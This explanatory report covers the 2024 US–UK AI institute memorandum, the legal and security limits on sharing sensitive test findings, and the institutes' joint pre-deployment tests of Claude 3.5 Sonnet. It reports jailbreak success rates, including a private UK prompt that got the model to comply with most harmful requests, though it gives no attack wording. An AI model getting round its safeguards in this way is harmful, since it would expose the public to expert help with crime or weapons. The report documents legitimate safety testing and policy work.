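# The US–UK AI institute partnership and the sharing of security-sensitive test findings

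## What did the United States and Britain agree in April 2024?

On 1 April 2024 the United States and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum of understanding on testing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The two countries' AI Safety Institutes, both new government bodies, were to develop tests together and exchange information. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, Britain's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, signed the memorandum in Washington. According to the Financial Times article *US UK ink AI pact modeled on intel sharing agreements* (2024), this was the first formal arrangement on AI safety between two countries. Both institutes have since changed their names, the American one twice, so this report calls them "the UK institute" and "the US institute".

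The institutes exist to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments agreed on roughly that definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, November 2023). Different models qualify as the technology advances, and the frontier models of April 2024 are far less capable than those of 2026.

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still respond to a bad result by delaying the release or strengthening the model's protections. If testers find a danger only after release, the public is already exposed to it. Outside testers who want to test this early need model access, meaning the developer's permission to run the unreleased model.

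The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, lists four things to test for: whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon, what it might do to society through bias or manipulation, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it could escape human control. Two kinds of finding cause most of the difficulty between governments, because either can produce knowledge that an attacker would want. A dangerous-capability result shows how far a model could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The results of a safeguard test show whether testers could get round the protections meant to prevent such help.

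### Why governments wanted their own testers

Until late 2023, the companies that built frontier models did nearly all the testing. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said at the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park that only the developers had tested new models for safety and that this "must change" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*).

His government had practical reasons. Companies had no common standard for testing, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require knowledge that states keep secret. For example, to judge whether a chatbot gives good advice on making a nerve agent, a tester has to know which steps are hard. The UK government therefore held that only governments could run evaluations touching national security. Ministers also expected to make policy on AI, and thought they would do it badly without staff who understood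 it.

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The plan for testing came out of a smaller meeting on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China is not on that list. The governments planned to test models before and after deployment, and to give the results to other countries where a model would be in use, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". This was generous on paper, since a popular American chatbot is used in most of the world, but the condition let each government decide how much to share.

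### Two unequal institutes

Sunak launched the UK institute at the end of the summit, on 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the existing Frontier AI Taskforce became the institute after spending four months building a research team. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on. The taskforce had started with £100 million, and the government promised to maintain its 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued.

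The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its founders gave it no power over companies. The founding paper describes it as "not a regulator" and gives it no responsibility for release decisions. It relied on companies to volunteer access to their models, and the Financial Times listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta among those that had volunteered their latest models for review. Donelan did not want to require access by law. She told TIME that it would be wrong "to rush to legislate", while her Labour counterpart, Peter Kyle, was promising to make companies share their test results with the government.

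Raimondo had announced the US institute one day before Sunak launched his. In the same speech, she promised that it would partner with the British one, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. The US Department of Commerce placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that develops measurements and technical standards, according to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models and help develop standards for testing them, in support of an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that week.

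Five months later, when the ministers signed the memorandum, the US institute had yet to begin its work, the Financial Times reported. Raimondo had appointed its director, Elizabeth Kelly, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. TIME put the American commitment at $10 million and Britain's at £100 million, then about $125 million. Donelan objected that the American figure left out expertise elsewhere in the US government. She also said the agreement gave the Americans a chance "to lean on us a little bit" while they set up.

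So Britain contributed the money and a working team of testers, and the United States contributed its AI companies. The companies were harder to replace, because the United States could eventually hire its own testers, but the UK institute would have had little frontier AI to test without American firms.

Both institutes changed names after elections in their countries. On 14 February 2025 Kyle, who had succeeded Donelan, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better suited its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).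 By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but some were still not doing so in December, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

Neither body has become a regulator under its new name. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and HM Treasury promised it an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The American centre is still part of NIST and works through voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit covers "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security.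 The remit also includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which is quite different from the language of 2023.

### The memorandum, clause by clause

The UK government published a note of a few hundred words on the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the day after the signing. Officials described it as a summary of "key elements", and its web page lists no update since. Neither government appears to have published the full text, though memoranda between the two countries are not necessarily secret. The White House posted the text of a later and wider one, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, signed in September 2025. Any close reading of the 2024 agreement therefore has to rely on the summary, and the signed document may contain more, for instance on how to handle classified material.

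The general aim is an "interoperable programme of work", meaning that each institute should be able to use what the other produces. Five specific intentions follow.

The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and processes. This matters because if one institute gives a model ten attempts at a hacking exercise and the other gives it one, their scores aren't comparable, and neither institute learns much from exchanging them.

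The two institutes intend to carry out "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This is the only item in the summary with a number, so it is the only one an outsider could easily check. It is also modest, because testing a model that anyone can already use requires no access to an unreleased product and need not expose a company's plans. The summary doesn't promise any joint testing before deployment, although pre-deployment testing was the main reason for creating the institutes. The words "at least" do allow for more, and the institutes tested unreleased models together later that year. Testing a public model is not always safer, since a working method for defeating the safeguards of a chatbot that millions of people use is arguably more dangerous than the same method for a model still in the laboratory.

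The two countries also agreed to conduct joint technical research, both to benefit "international scientific knowledge" and to align their AI safety policies. Scientists usually publish such work, so this part of the agreement requires the least trust.

The institutes intend to "explore" staff exchanges, which does not commit them to any. An exchange would matter because a researcher who spends six months at the other institute learns which results worried people and which tests nobody believes, and little of that reaches written reports.

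Finally, the institutes intend to share information across the whole "breadth of their activities", but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". That breadth includes test methods, raw scores, dangerous-capability results and ways around a model's safeguards. How much of this they can share depends on each country's laws and on contracts, presumably including those with developers, who may have made confidentiality a condition of access. These limits vary with the kind of finding. The summary contains no examples or list of exceptions, so it is unclear whether the limits affect a few rare cases or most of the findings that matter.

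The verb "intend" applies to all five. Governments commonly choose a memorandum of understanding when they want to record a plan without creating a legal duty, and British practice is to use softer verbs where a treaty would use "shall". The summary contains no deadline, no category of finding that one side must report to the other, and no procedure for a refusal. An institute could therefore withhold an alarming result without breaching anything in the published wording.

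The two governments "remain committed, individually and jointly" to building similar partnerships with other countries, and they intend to work with other governments on international standards for safety testing. The commitment to future partnerships is worded more strongly than anything the two promised each other, probably only because a general ambition is easy to state. Even so, they meant the arrangement as a model for others from the beginning.

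### How ministers described it

Ministers described the partnership more warmly than the text of the agreement did. Donelan told TIME that Britain was working "hand in glove" with the US government, and that the agreement "puts meat on the bones" of the cooperation announced at Bletchley. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* and the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024) promised that the institutes would "work seamlessly" and that both countries would share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models. Neither press release mentions the limits of law and contract.

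Some accounts went beyond the official summary. The UK AI Security Institute's notice, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, included a plan to "share model access". The summary contains no such plan, and it was unclear whether the institutes could share access, since it depended on the developers. Computer Weekly's *US and UK agree AI safety collaboration* reported the intention to run a joint test as a commitment. In a joint interview with Reuters, carried in The Star's *US, Britain announce partnership on AI safety, testing* (2024), Donelan spoke of areas that the two sides were "dividing and conquering". The summary does not mention a division of labour. If the institutes did split the work, each would depend on the other's results in fields it had not tested itself, and a gap in sharing would do more harm than if both tested everything.

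The Financial Times reported that the partnership was modelled on the one between GCHQ and the National Security Agency, the British and American signals intelligence agencies. SiliconANGLE's *US and UK governments agree deal to collaborate on AI safety testing* (2024) attributed the comparison to Donelan, but the Financial Times made it in its own voice, without naming a source. The comparison had some basis on the British side, where the testers drew on the National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ. But it is hard to credit as a description of the agreement, because intelligence agencies exchange secrets under settled rules for handling them, and the published summary contains no such rules. It may describe how close the two governments hoped to become.

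Donelan followed the agreement's wording more closely in Parliament. Her statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (Donelan, 2024), repeated the five intentions almost word for word, including the word "intend" and the limits on sharing, and added that the institutes were already aligning their scientific methods.

Test methods are easier to share than security-sensitive findings. British testers might discover, a week before an American company releases a model, that it can talk a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen, or that one short prompt switches off its safeguards. The US institute would have good reason to want the details, but anyone who stole them would have instructions for misusing the model. The memorandum allowed the British to share such a finding if law and contract permitted, but did not require them to. The institutes' later conduct, unlike the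 memorandum's text, can at least partly show whether such close allies actually give each other findings that could cause harm if leaked.

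## Which test findings are sensitive, and what can stop a government from passing them on?

Testing a frontier model produces several kinds of material, from findings that would be safe to publish to details that could help someone make a biological weapon. The memorandum's summary refers to all of it as "information". In practice, whether an institute can pass material on depends on what kind it is and who else has a claim to it.

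### What a leak would do

Test methods and the software that runs the tests are the least sensitive, and much of this is already public. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, and released more of the code behind its tests in June 2026. But the institute says the work is too sensitive for it to publish "the full scope of our methods and research objectives", so the Washington think tank CEPA is too generous in crediting it with publishing its methods and findings instead of keeping them proprietary. A complete list of what testers check would also show an attacker what they don't check. And some techniques for getting the best performance out of a model are as useful to a company building a stronger model as to a tester.

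A summary score, such as the share of hacking exercises a model completed, contains no instructions for misuse. If it leaks before release, the developer suffers most, because rivals learn how capable the model is while they still have time to respond. Criminals also gain a little, because they can compare scores to choose which model to try first. Most of the commercial harm ends on release day, when outsiders can run their own tests.

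Leaked test questions make a test unreliable. Developers train models on text from the internet, and if the questions and answers get into that text, a model can repeat what it has memorised, which leads testers to overestimate its abilities. A developer who had seen the questions could also train a model to refuse exactly those, and the testers would underestimate the danger. Either way, the institute needs new questions, which in biology only a few specialists can write.

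Test questions can also expose the secret knowledge that governments bring to the testing. If a test focuses on one obscure step in making a weapon, a careful reader can infer that a government considers that step important.

Full transcripts are more dangerous because they include the model's answers. If a chatbot gave good advice during a test on how to grow a pathogen, the transcript contains that advice, perhaps with an expert's notes on which parts were right. A working attack on a model's safeguards is about as dangerous, since anyone who has it can get such advice directly from the model. A leak of either could harm people who have no connection with the company or the institutes.

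Tests of hacking ability can also turn up new flaws in other people's software. If details of a flaw leak, this harms the software's makers and users, who may not even know the test took place. Both the United States and Britain run an "equities process", in which officials decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for their own intelligence agencies to use. A government that keeps a flaw secret may not want even an ally's AI testers to know about it.

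The model itself is the most sensitive. Anyone who stole its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, could run a copy on their own computers and remove the safeguards, and nobody could take the copy back. Testers usually only get to use the model on the developer's own systems, though they may also see material that customers don't. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards along with the models. It is still unclear how to give outsiders this much access without creating new leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examined this problem through three workshops at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, with Google's support.

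### Contracts with developers

The US institute got its access to models through agreements with the companies. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. Under them, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In the same announcement, the institute said it planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute".

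That sentence is the best public evidence that the companies expected the two institutes to discuss their findings, because it would be hard to give joint advice on a model's weaknesses without doing so. But it describes a plan for giving feedback and doesn't show that the Americans could hand over transcripts or a working bypass. NIST's announcement included no confidentiality terms, and the agreements do not appear to be public. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding. That may not settle whether the findings must be kept secret, because parties to a loose agreement often sign a separate, binding confidentiality agreement.

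A typical confidentiality clause defines what counts as confidential, limits the purposes for which the recipient may use it, and names who may see it. Sharing it with anyone else requires the supplier's written consent. Under such a clause, one institute would need a developer's written consent to pass confidential material to the other, unless the developer's contract already names the other institute as a permitted recipient.

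Ownership of the results can be just as awkward. If a British civil servant finds a way round a model's safeguards, British taxpayers paid for the work, but the tester may have succeeded only by using the company's unreleased model and private documents. The company and the institute could reasonably disagree about whether the finding is the company's confidential information, so a well-drafted contract settles this in advance.

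Even where a contract doesn't address sharing, an institute has a strong reason to ask the company before passing findings to another government. Companies give access voluntarily, and a company that learned of weaknesses in its model from a foreign official might be slower to hand over the next one.

Researchers outside government face a more basic version of the same problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper describes, from personal experience, confusing non-disclosure agreements, reporting channels that differ between companies, and companies with an incentive to play down what researchers find. A government institute has a stronger negotiating position than a lone researcher, but companies have the same incentive to play down its findings. That is harder to do when a second government has also seen the evidence.

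The 2024 terms are also out of date. By May 2026 the two agreements were continuing but had been renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month the US institute added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A renegotiation is an obvious time to change who may see the results, so the favorable 2024 sentence about Britain is weak evidence of what the companies and the US government permit now.

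### Company secrets and public records

Some limits apply whatever the contract contains. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, an American official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime and can lose their job. The act has no general exception for friendly governments, so an official at the US institute needs the company's consent or some other legal basis to send the British government a description of how the company's safeguards work. British officials owe companies a duty of confidence, which companies can enforce in court.

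Developers must also consider what a journalist or a competitor could obtain from an institute's files under freedom-of-information law, since in both countries anyone may ask a public body for its records. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information counts as confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A promise of secrecy from the US institute therefore restrains officials and also helps them refuse a request. Sharing the material freely could weaken the claim that it is private.

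Once a finding reaches the UK institute, a British public body also holds it. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts confidential information obtained from another state, but officials normally have to weigh this exemption against the public interest in disclosure. They would almost certainly refuse to release a working bypass. They are less certain to withhold a score that is merely embarrassing, and an American company's lawyers may dislike leaving that decision to British officials and tribunals.

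### Classification and the originator's veto

A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would damage national security. A person can read a classified document only if they have a clearance, which follows a background investigation, need that particular document for their work, and have an approved room and computer. AI researchers mostly come from universities and technology companies, and many are foreign nationals, whom governments find harder to clear. Classification can therefore keep a finding from colleagues in the same office as well as from another country.

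In AI testing, a model's answers often become sensitive when an expert marks them. A model's answer to a question about nerve agents may be right or wrong, but when a government chemist marks it correct, the marked answer confirms something the government may have kept secret for decades. An overall score for a hundred such answers reveals much less, so officials may be able to release the score while withholding the answers.

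Although the US institute's remit covers unclassified evaluations, testing has moved towards classified settings. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the three companies' models were to be tested in classified environments, and CEPA reports that a classified American benchmarking process has been in place since June 2026. Not every result from a classified environment is secret, but somebody has to review a result before it leaves that environment, and the British recipient may need a clearance.

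Since 1961, a general security agreement has covered the classified material that Britain and the United States give each other. Under agreements of this type, the recipient protects the material about as well as the sender would, uses it only for the agreed purpose, and asks the sender before showing it to a third country. Both countries also belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust" and rested on this alliance.

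Bradley knows the arrangement from the inside but is hardly a neutral judge of it. The alliance's secure networks and trust between officials mainly connect intelligence agencies, so they help the institutes less than it might seem. The UK institute belongs to a science ministry and the American one to a standards agency, so each may have to send its secrets through a colleague in another building. A security agreement governs how the recipient treats what it gets, but does not oblige either side to send anything.

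Originator control also gives whoever supplied a piece of information a veto over who else may receive it, even after others have passed it on. If the National Security Agency (NSA) gives the US institute a secret for use in a test, the institute can't share it with the UK without the NSA's permission. Agencies mark documents to show who may read them. One American marking, NOFORN, excludes all foreign nationals, including the British, and others list the countries whose officials may read the document.

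Without the rule, an agency would lose control of its secrets once it shared them, and would soon stop sharing. But one report can be subject to several vetoes. The US institute also works with the Department of Energy, which looks after American nuclear weapons, under an agreement on AI testing that the Commerce Department announced during the Biden administration. A single test report could contain the Energy Department's nuclear knowledge, an NSA assessment and a company's trade secrets. The department, the NSA or the company could then stop the whole report from being shared.

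Intelligence agencies use tearlines to make sensitive reports easier to share. The author puts a less sensitive version below a line on the page, and readers with permission can detach that part and pass it on. An AI test report could work the same way, with a plain warning below the line and the supporting details above it. The author has to write it this way from the start, because separating the sensitive material from the rest of a finished report is slow and easy to get wrong.

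### Export control

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as to goods. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, emailing controlled technology to London is an export, and explaining it to a British researcher visiting Maryland can count as one too. Most of an institute's work is unaffected because the controls generally do not cover published material. The difficult cases, such as technical help with producing certain pathogens or building hacking tools, are the most important for safety.

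Security researchers faced this problem years before the institutes existed. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control technology for intrusion software. Researchers objected that they might need a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. A report on a software flaw that an AI model has found would probably fit this exemption, but it is less clear that any exemption would cover a transcript full of biological information.

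Export controls normally require only paperwork between these two countries, because Britain faces few American restrictions and the rules contain an exception for many transfers to the agencies of friendly governments. But politics can change this barrier faster than any of the others, since the executive branch can tighten the rules without Congress. Washington issued new export restrictions in June 2026.

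### One finding, followed through

When the UK institute tests an American company's unreleased model, it may find a reliable way past the model's biological safeguards. Something like this has happened. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. "Allowed" is probably too strong, since getting an answer out of a chatbot is only one of many steps towards a weapon.

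The tester tells the developer first, because only the developer can repair the model. The contract exists partly for this purpose, so consent is not an obstacle, though the developer's competence might be. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK institute have supported public reporting schemes for safeguard bypasses but warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. According to Rowe's summary of the same advice, *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, a developer without mature procedures might not handle a reported bypass properly.

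The UK institute next wants to tell the Americans. It asks the developer for permission unless its contract names the US institute. The developer may well agree, since the US institute is probably testing the same model, but it may prefer to wait until it has a fix to announce. It could also send the finding to the Americans directly, in which case the British contract no longer matters.

If the tester used questions from a government defence laboratory, that laboratory has to approve their release. Officials then decide whether the marked transcripts need classification. If they do, the file moves to a secure network, and the US institute has to find someone with the right clearance to read it. Somebody in London also has to check Britain's own export rules, in case the transcripts count as controlled technology. The contracts are not public, so the details will differ from company to company,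 but the finding would probably divide roughly like this:

| Part of the finding | How it could travel | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ran the test | Openly | The UK institute |
| A warning that the safeguards fail, with a severity score | Ordinary official email | The developer, unless its contract already permits this |
| The private biology questions | Restricted list of named readers | Whoever wrote them |
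| Marked transcripts and the working bypass | Secure or classified network | The developer, the authors of the questions and the officials responsible for classification and exports |
| The model | From the developer to the US institute only | The developer |

The warning is the easiest useful part to send, and its value depends on whether the Americans already have access to the model. If they do, they would know where to look and could search for the weakness themselves, though they would be repeating work the British had already done. Otherwise, they would have to trust the British finding without checking it. A pre-deployment test may leave only days before the release, and consent to share findings is much less useful after the launch.

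When an American tester makes the discovery, the sequence is reversed and probably slower, because the Trade Secrets Act applies from the start and more agencies may have contributed secrets to the test.

The institutes can share findings more easily when the developer has given both of them access. Burges Salmon reports that both tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and that Anthropic changed the design as a result. Two teams that have both seen a company's safeguards can discuss them without revealing much that is new. Once the developer has fixed the problems, some details can even be made public. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute welcomed both accounts in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and said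 the purpose was to help governments understand the risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A developer can fix its model's safeguards but not the mathematics behind cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that in recent months, researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

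The statement describes no immediate threat to the public. But the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so changing or withdrawing an AI model would not remove them. The remedy is to move the world's computers to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards based on different mathematics that were already being introduced to defend against quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Under Britain's timetable, even the highest-priority systems have until the end of 2030. These findings could therefore stay sensitive for years, whereas a bypass may lose most of its value to an attacker within weeks.

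In July 2026, Anthropic openly published two other advances of this kind in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One concerned a proposed signature scheme and the other a deliberately reduced version of a common cipher, and neither affected any system in use. The company seems to have decided whether to publish based on whether anyone was relying on what it had broken.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US institute that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). A small circle in Washington knew about this for months. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. When the NSA finally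 warned the public on 2 December, it did not identify the affected systems, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid and confirmed that it affected algorithms in current use, but would not name them. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". This is how an official under originator control would answer. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's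 assessment.

So a very sensitive AI finding did reach Britain from the US in some form. Whitehouse didn't say when, so the NCSC could have known since the summer or for only a few days. He also didn't make clear how much the British received. He called the discovery valid, which suggests that the NCSC's mathematicians had seen some evidence, though he may have been relying on the NSA's judgement.

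It is clearer how the finding reached Britain's cyber agency. It came from an American partner, through channels much older than either AI institute. According to VandeHei, the companies told the US institute, among others. There is no comparable public account of anyone telling the UK institute, and the companies' joint statement mentions only the US government. If the NSA supplied the details on the usual terms, the NCSC would have needed the NSA's permission to share them with British testers. Without those details, testers with access to a similar model could find the same weakness and report it as an ordinary result, unaware that two governments were treating it as a secret.

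## What did the two institutes share in the joint tests of 2024?

In 2024 the institutes moved from passing results in one direction to testing the same unreleased models side by side. The public evidence for that year is mainly one sentence about a June test and two long technical reports from November and December.

### June 2024: British results go to Washington

On 20 June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then its most capable model. The company disclosed in the release's safety document, the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, that the UK institute had tested a near-final version of the model and then "shared their results with the US AI Safety Institute" under the memorandum.

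The US institute probably couldn't have produced such results itself, because it had no access agreement with Anthropic until August. Anthropic described the exchange in the past tense when it released the model, so the US institute had the results by then, though it may have only just received them. Anthropic presumably agreed to the exchange, since the company announced it.

It is unclear whether the UK institute sent a page of scores or a full set of transcripts, and Anthropic did not say which risks the institute had tested for. Hersey (2024) reported in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* that the institute had confirmed the test to MLex, a news service that covers regulation, and said it would publish only part of the results at some point. Hersey understood this to be only the second model that any developer had submitted to the institute. The American institute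 received British results months before the public saw any.

The test may have been shallow. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online commentary on the release, Stein-Perlman (2024) inferred that the British testers got the most limited kind of access, since Anthropic would have advertised anything better. Anthropic had used "internal research techniques" to obtain answers that the model would normally refuse to give, and Stein-Perlman took "internal" to mean that outside testers did not use them. This is an argument from silence and could be wrong. If it is right, the model's refusals may have hidden some of its abilities from the testers, and the findings shared with the Americans may have understated what it could do.

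The stakes were also fairly low. Anthropic's policy did not require a full evaluation of this model, because its training had not crossed the threshold for one, and the company judged that the model posed no risk of catastrophic harm. The exchange shows that the institutes could share test findings, but probably not that they could share an alarming one.

### November 2024: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

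When Anthropic reached its agreement with the US institute in August, co-founder Jack Clark said the work with the Americans would build on the earlier British test, according to Jackson. The first model both institutes are known to have tested before release was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October under the same name as the June model.

Four weeks later, on 19 November, the institutes published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a technical report of about 50 pages. They had tested the model's abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. For comparison, they ran some of the tests on the June version of Sonnet and on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

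Both institutes tested the model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which it had to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The model worked as an agent, so it could run commands and use software tools over many steps. Both institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking contests. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 tasks (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The standard error, which estimates how much a score might change with a different selection of tasks, is about seven percentage points for each model, or three tasks. Comparing the models task by task is fairer because they attempted the same 40, but a one-task gap is still at most about one standard error of the difference. In their technical report,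 the institutes described the gap as smaller than the measurement error.

Two other results support this. Averaged over single attempts, the upgraded Sonnet scored 26.5%, slightly ahead of the next best comparison model at 25.8%. The US institute also ran the released version on the same tasks for its December report, and the model solved 35%, the same score as the model that had outscored Sonnet in November.

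The UK institute used 47 tasks. Fifteen came from a public student-style competition called CSAW, and internal and outside hacking experts had written the other 32 privately. Reviewers graded each task by the skill it required. Of the 14 tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, the upgraded Sonnet solved five (36%) and the best comparison model solved four (29%). The summary has two headline comparisons for hacking, one with the new model behind and the other with it ahead, and in each, the models differed by only one task.

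The two sets of tasks are too different for the results to be pooled into a larger, more reliable sample. A combined percentage would mostly reflect how many tasks of each kind the testers had. The American set ranged from a puzzle that the first human team solved in two minutes to one that took almost 25 hours, and the upgraded Sonnet solved nothing that had taken the first team longer than 75 minutes. The British headline figure covers one band of difficulty and leaves out 29 easier tasks, on which the model scored 90%. The "best comparison model" also came from different groups of models, because the British hacking results don't include o1-preview.

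In addition to the automated tests, the British testers gave the model hints on tasks it had failed, to find out how much human help it needed. In one hard exercise, the model consistently found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the most important one. In an easier exercise, it failed to write a working attack even after the tester supplied the right strategy and an outline of the code.

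**Software and AI development.** The US institute gave the upgraded Sonnet nine public tasks in which it had to improve a machine-learning system, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. On a scale where 0% is no improvement and 100% is the best human result, the model averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model. The difference was not statistically significant. The UK institute used 14 groups of tasks, more than half of them adapted from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The upgraded Sonnet scored 66% on software engineering, against 64% for the best comparison model, and 47% on general reasoning, against 35%. The UK institute acknowledged that it ran some tasks fewer times than it had intended.

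**Biology.** The US institute asked the model 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical laboratory skills such as interpreting DNA sequences and correcting faulty procedures. The model did clearly worse than human experts on three of the five question sets and about as well as they did on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software. The institute noted that it had tested only ordinary research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons.

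The report lists biology as an area both institutes assessed, but contains no British biology results. The only explanation given is that "UK AISI is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". As a result, the public report does not directly address whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, one of the main questions the institutes existed to answer.

**Safeguards.** Both institutes sent the model harmful requests together with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop it refusing. One of the UK institute's attacks got the model to comply with 77.8% of the requests in HarmBench, a public set, on the first try, and with 97.8% in five tries. The UK institute also used a private set of requests about criminal activity, developed with advice from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The same attack worked on those requests 71.8% of the time on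 the first try.

The US institute scored answers to HarmBench requests on a scale from one (useless) to five (expert help). Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored one. With each of the four jailbreaks in the published results, at least half scored four or five. The institutes considered this consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. Anthropic still released the model.

### An attack shared but not published

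The safeguard tests contain the clearest evidence that the institutes exchanged sensitive material. Two of the four attacks in the American results came from the UK institute. One was a public attack that the institute had slightly modified. The other was a private prompt that it had written to defeat the June version of Sonnet, using a publicly known technique. This prompt also produced the 77.8% above.

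The US institute ran its tests before the October release, so it must have received both attacks by then. The institutes published how well the attacks worked but not their wording or the names of the techniques. The UK institute therefore gave its US counterpart a working way around a commercial model's safeguards while keeping the details from the public. The modified public attack doesn't appear in the UK results, and outsiders know it was shared only because the US institute mentioned its source.

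This exchange was less risky than it sounds, because the prompt was based on a known technique and public attacks also worked well against the weak safeguards of 2024. If the prompt had leaked, criminals would have gained little that they couldn't find online. The US institute also had its own access to the model, which made sharing easier. Sharing the only known method of defeating much stronger safeguards would be a harder decision.

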